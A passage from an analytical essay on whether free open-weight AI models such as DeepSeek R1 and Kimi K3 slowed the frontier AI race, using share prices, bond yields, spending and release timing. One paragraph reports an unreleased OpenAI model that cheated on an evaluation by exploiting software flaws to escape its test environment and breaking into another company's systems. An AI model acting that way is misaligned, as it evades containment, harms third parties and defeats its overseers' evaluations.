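| Free copies calm the race | Falls, or grows more slowly | Slows | No firm prediction |
| Profit moves to complements | Holds up where the complements sell well | No firm prediction | Companies open models that help them sell something else |
| Developers try to escape competition | Rises, if a lead lasts long enough to pay | Quickens | The best models stay closed |
| The main prize is not for sale | Barely responds to free copies | Hard to judge from public releases | The best models stay inside the company for a time |

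Continued spending would count against the calming view but wouldn't show which of the last three views was right, since all three allow for it.

### A cheap model and an expensive one

R1 came out on 20 January 2025 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific questions. Taboga gives its price as $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of o1-preview's $15 and $60. R1 was also several times cheaper than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did no lengthy reasoning.

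K3 was as close to the frontier as R1 but much less of a bargain. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Running the index's tests cost 57 percent less with K3 than with Fable 5, but several times as much as with GLM-5.2. Moonshot had published K3's weights by 28 July, according to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026).

### Where the losses fell

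Taboga compared how share prices changed around the two releases, measuring from the closing price on the first day of a short window to the closing price on the last. The R1 window, from Friday 24 January to Monday 27 January 2025, covers one day of trading, and the K3 window, from 15 to 17 July 2026, covers two days.

| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
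| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu (owner of Z.ai) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by about the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell the most. Taboga attributes this to investors learning different things from the two models. DeepSeek reported a very low training cost. If that was right, developers would need fewer chips than investors had assumed, which was bad for Nvidia.

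Moonshot made no such claim about K3. Investors learned that one more company could sell a near-frontier model at near-frontier prices, which was worst for companies selling similar models, such as Zhipu, which had just lost its place as maker of the best open-weight model. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have other large businesses, hardly moved. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0 percent and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8 percent, but they traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may not be very informative.

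The explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it because Taboga did not try to separate the effects of the releases from those of other news. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and the July window also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. He warns that the releases' effects may even have been larger than the falls, since good news at the same time could have hidden part of the damage.

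His windows are also a problem. He opened the R1 window four days after the release because market commentators said investors reacted then. Choosing dates that way makes him almost certain to find a large fall.

Even if the releases caused every fall in share prices, the falls would not show that developers would race less, because share prices reflect expected profits and a company can expect lower profits and still race. Nvidia's fall in January 2025 is the closest to a forecast about racing, because it implied that investors expected developers to buy fewer chips.

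### What bond prices add

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tracked the yields on US government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets) around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. He measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlapped.

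Relative to their trend, yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open-weight releases. The movements roughly cancelled when the two kinds of release were pooled.

The difference between open and closed releases persisted when he used other window lengths and when he compared it with randomly drawn dates. The rise around open releases was less robust, and in some tests he couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary trend. He found no consistent difference based on how good a model was, how far it trailed the frontier or, among open models, whether it was Chinese.

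Investors may therefore have treated open and closed releases as different kinds of news, but the study doesn't show what difference they saw. In theory, long-term yields rise if people expect either much faster growth, which makes saving less necessary, or a catastrophe, which makes it pointless. Björkegren suggests a more ordinary possibility, that open models lead many more companies to borrow to build their own systems. That would increase investment in AI but would be little evidence about the few companies at the frontier.

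A smaller prize for those companies should lower the share prices of the big American technology firms. Björkegren found hints that these shares did worse around open releases, especially in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

### Spending after the releases

The forecast implied by Nvidia's fall was wrong. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, from $44 billion to $82 billion.

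Less time has passed since K3, but early figures suggest the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with about twice the total computing power. However, most of these chips must have been ordered before K3 was released.

Chip sales are a rough measure of racing, because companies also buy chips to serve existing models, including free ones. Developers' own budgets are a better guide. Besides tripling its compute budget for 2026, OpenAI expected its data centres to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, put long-term compute plans at $517 billion for Anthropic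 and $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic later reported a higher figure in its accounts.

Nothing here looks like a retreat. But these budgets include serving customers, so they don't show how much either company added to its research.

### How quickly rivals answered

A week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model on X and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct statement by a leading developer that a free rival made it hurry. OpenAI's launch of its o3-mini model on 31 January is weaker evidence, because Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away.

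Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days of K3, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index. Google also released new models, including the fast Gemini 3.6 Flash. No company can train a frontier model in a few days, so K3 could have affected only the launch dates. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments, as drug companies apparently did with new products when generics threatened their old ones. He adds that no public evidence confirms the speculation about AI developers.

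Opus 5 also overtook models from OpenAI. Anthropic would have had a reason to release it that month even if K3 had never existed.

The Chinese developers were also competing with one another. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described them as releasing models at shorter intervals after GLM-5.2 surprised the industry. MiniMax was already working on a model almost as large as K3. If free copies discourage developers from racing, they should discourage companies like these, which have little to sell besides their models and lost the most on the stock market.

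Release dates show that developers hurried, but not whether they took less care. There is one piece of evidence of restraint. In a podcast interview shortly after K3 appeared, Altman described an unreleased OpenAI model that had cheated on an evaluation. It exploited several unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then broke into another company's systems to get the answers. OpenAI paused training to rethink its containment, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026). A company racing without restraint would not have paused, but OpenAI was reacting to an alarming incident, not to lost profit.

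Governments also affect release dates. According to the Reuters report, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before K3 because of security concerns.

### What developers opened and what they kept closed

After R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its strongest models closed. The gpt-oss models were fast reasoning models, and people could run the smaller one on an ordinary graphics card.

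Taboga also cites Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Nemotron models as American responses. Both families already existed in 2024, so R1 cannot explain why those companies began releasing weights, although it may have encouraged them to continue. Nvidia went further than most by publishing training data and methods for some Nemotron models, which suits its business of selling chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

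Meta moved in the opposite direction. Through Llama, it had done more than any other American company to popularize open weights, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use the model on Meta's terms. Meta earns its money from advertising, so under the complements argument it had a good reason to keep its models free. It may have changed course because it came to see a strong model as an advantage worth keeping. K3 was not a factor, since Muse Spark came out before it.

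By July 2026, the openness of AI models had become a public dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter supporting open models, which OpenAI and Google signed and Anthropic declined to sign, according to Caixin. OpenAI's official position was that progress by Chinese open-weight models was no argument against openness. This was in tension with a warning from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that a world dominated by such models could lead to "full AI communism", Scientific American reported.

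Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips. By releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies run the model in their data centres and still sell access itself.

The complements argument explains most of these decisions, but not Meta's. OpenAI's and Google's decisions also fit the escape view, because both companies gave away models below the frontier and charged for those at the frontier.

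### Why they kept investing

Growing demand is the simplest explanation. The leaders' sales rose faster than ever, even though free models were expected to take their business. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) gives the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as an annual rate.

| Date | Combined revenue, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025, just before R1 | $6.5 billion |
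| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026, just after K3 | $105 billion |

The six leading Chinese AI companies, which release most of the strongest open-weight models, earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Taboga argues that cheaper AI led people to use more of it, as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. On OpenRouter, too, the leading American developers lost share while their volume grew.

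The two releases are therefore only a limited test of the calming view, which predicts that developers will slow down when free copies take away their profit. Anthropic was still close to breaking even in late 2026, but its sales had more than tripled in eight months, so it has not yet faced the situation that view describes. The evidence counts heavily against the idea that near-frontier free models quickly shrink the leaders' business, but we can learn much less from it about how developers would behave if their business did shrink.

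Altman gave a version of the demand explanation. He said he expected intelligence to become a commodity, and listed OpenAI's lasting advantages as the scale of its computing power, its ability to build more, and its customers' habits. In Huxiu's account, he thought even modest margins would pay for continued training of giant models if revenue reached trillions of dollars. A 10 percent margin on $1 trillion would be $100 billion a year, twice OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The same margin on the two companies' combined revenue rate in August, $105 billion, would be about $10 billion. His justification for current spending therefore depends on revenue growth that may not happen.

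The wish to escape competition is harder to distinguish from a response to demand. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). He had seen estimates that China was only four months behind, and he predicted a contest to build the most intelligent and efficient models at the best cost per task (ifeng, 2026, *OpenAI总裁首次评价Kimi K3，还提到了中美模型差距*). Altman wanted OpenAI to have the best model at every price, including cheap and open ones. These are the plans of a company trying to stay ahead of a close rival, but executives would tell investors the same things anyway, and other closed developers were pressing OpenAI at least as hard as Moonshot was.

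Some of the spending was planned before R1's release. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 came out, and they must have worked on it for months. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. That growth matched an earlier projection, which gives no sign that R1 changed the trend.

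Plans that developers made before a release explain less of what they do as time passes. OpenAI had almost a year after R1 to reconsider its 2026 budget, and Anthropic sought more compute because its customers wanted more, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Earlier plans are a much stronger explanation for what developers did after K3, because they had already signed contracts for most of the chips they used in the months that followed.

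### A prize that nobody sells

All three explanations assume that developers want sales, but developers may also want better models for their own work. Anthropic regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 the then-unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code as before, though the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers were also using more AI. By October 2026, the value of their coding agents' work, at customer prices, was doubling about every month.

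METR examined the effect on research in much more detail. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

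METR's tentative guess was that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the main reasons for caution:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.
- It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.
- Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent real research.

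Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips. He uses a formula in which

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone, for instance by adding AI researchers, speeds up progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. After accounting for the extra compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. His argument gives developers another reason to keep spending, because AI that helps with research makes each additional chip more useful.

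Outsiders cannot see some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a pattern of one jump followed by ordinary progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A free copy of a released model can't remove this prize, because the developer has been using the original since before its release. Suppose an internal model doubles a developer's research speed, and a free equivalent arrives eight months later, roughly the gap estimated earlier from Anthropic's Mythos and the average lag. By then the developer has done sixteen months' worth of ordinary research. The copy may help rivals work faster from then on, but the developer keeps the eight extra months of progress and is probably using a better internal model at that point.

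The weights also leave out much of what the developer has learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So it thought its methods and internal results were worth keeping secret, whatever happened to the models it sold.

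Developers pay for internal research partly from sales, so free models could still slow that research by reducing sales, unless investors covered the difference. Altman described a cycle in which a stronger model attracts more use, which pays for training the next one. So far, developers' sales have kept growing.

Anthropic's public statements also treat the race as more than a contest for customers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. But the company had said it would slow or pause only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would merely change who leads. Free copies of slightly older models would not assure it that those developers had slowed.

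Rivalry between the United States and China is another reason to race, and it doesn't depend on selling models. Brockman said it was important for the United States to stay ahead, and Beijing has made leadership in AI a national priority. A government that wants a military or intelligence advantage needs a model its rival lacks. An open release gives both sides the same model, so each still has a reason to want the next one first.

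A strong free model from one country may make the contest seem more urgent to the other. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the American lead to weeks. At the same time, Xi Jinping was calling for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai. Taboga notes that Chinese developers benefit from state-backed investment funds and vouchers for computing power, but he could not separate the effect of that support from that of ordinary commercial strategy. Growing sales and private investment are enough to explain the American companies' spending without national rivalry.

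### The missing comparison

Nobody knows what developers would have spent if R1 and K3 had never appeared. OpenAI's compute budget tripled from about $17 billion in 2025 to $50 billion in 2026. If it would otherwise have quadrupled to $67 billion, open models cut it by a quarter, and the view that they calm the race was partly right, even though the published figures show only rapid growth.

The opposite error is also possible. Cheap models may have introduced many companies to AI, some of which then bought the leaders' products. In that case, the leaders would have earned less without R1 and might have spent less too.

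Comparing developers doesn't solve the problem, because all of their customers gained access to the same free models at the same time. The companies most exposed to K3, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, could eventually provide a partial test if they cut back while diversified companies such as Alibaba did not. It is too early to tell less than five months after K3's release, and MiniMax had begun its next large model before K3 came out.

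Slower growth in OpenAI's capacity would be only weak evidence that competition from free models was holding it back. OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts by the end of 2027. If that means 12, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Competition from free models could cause a slowdown of that size, but so could a shortage of chips or electricity, or the difficulty of tripling anything already so large.
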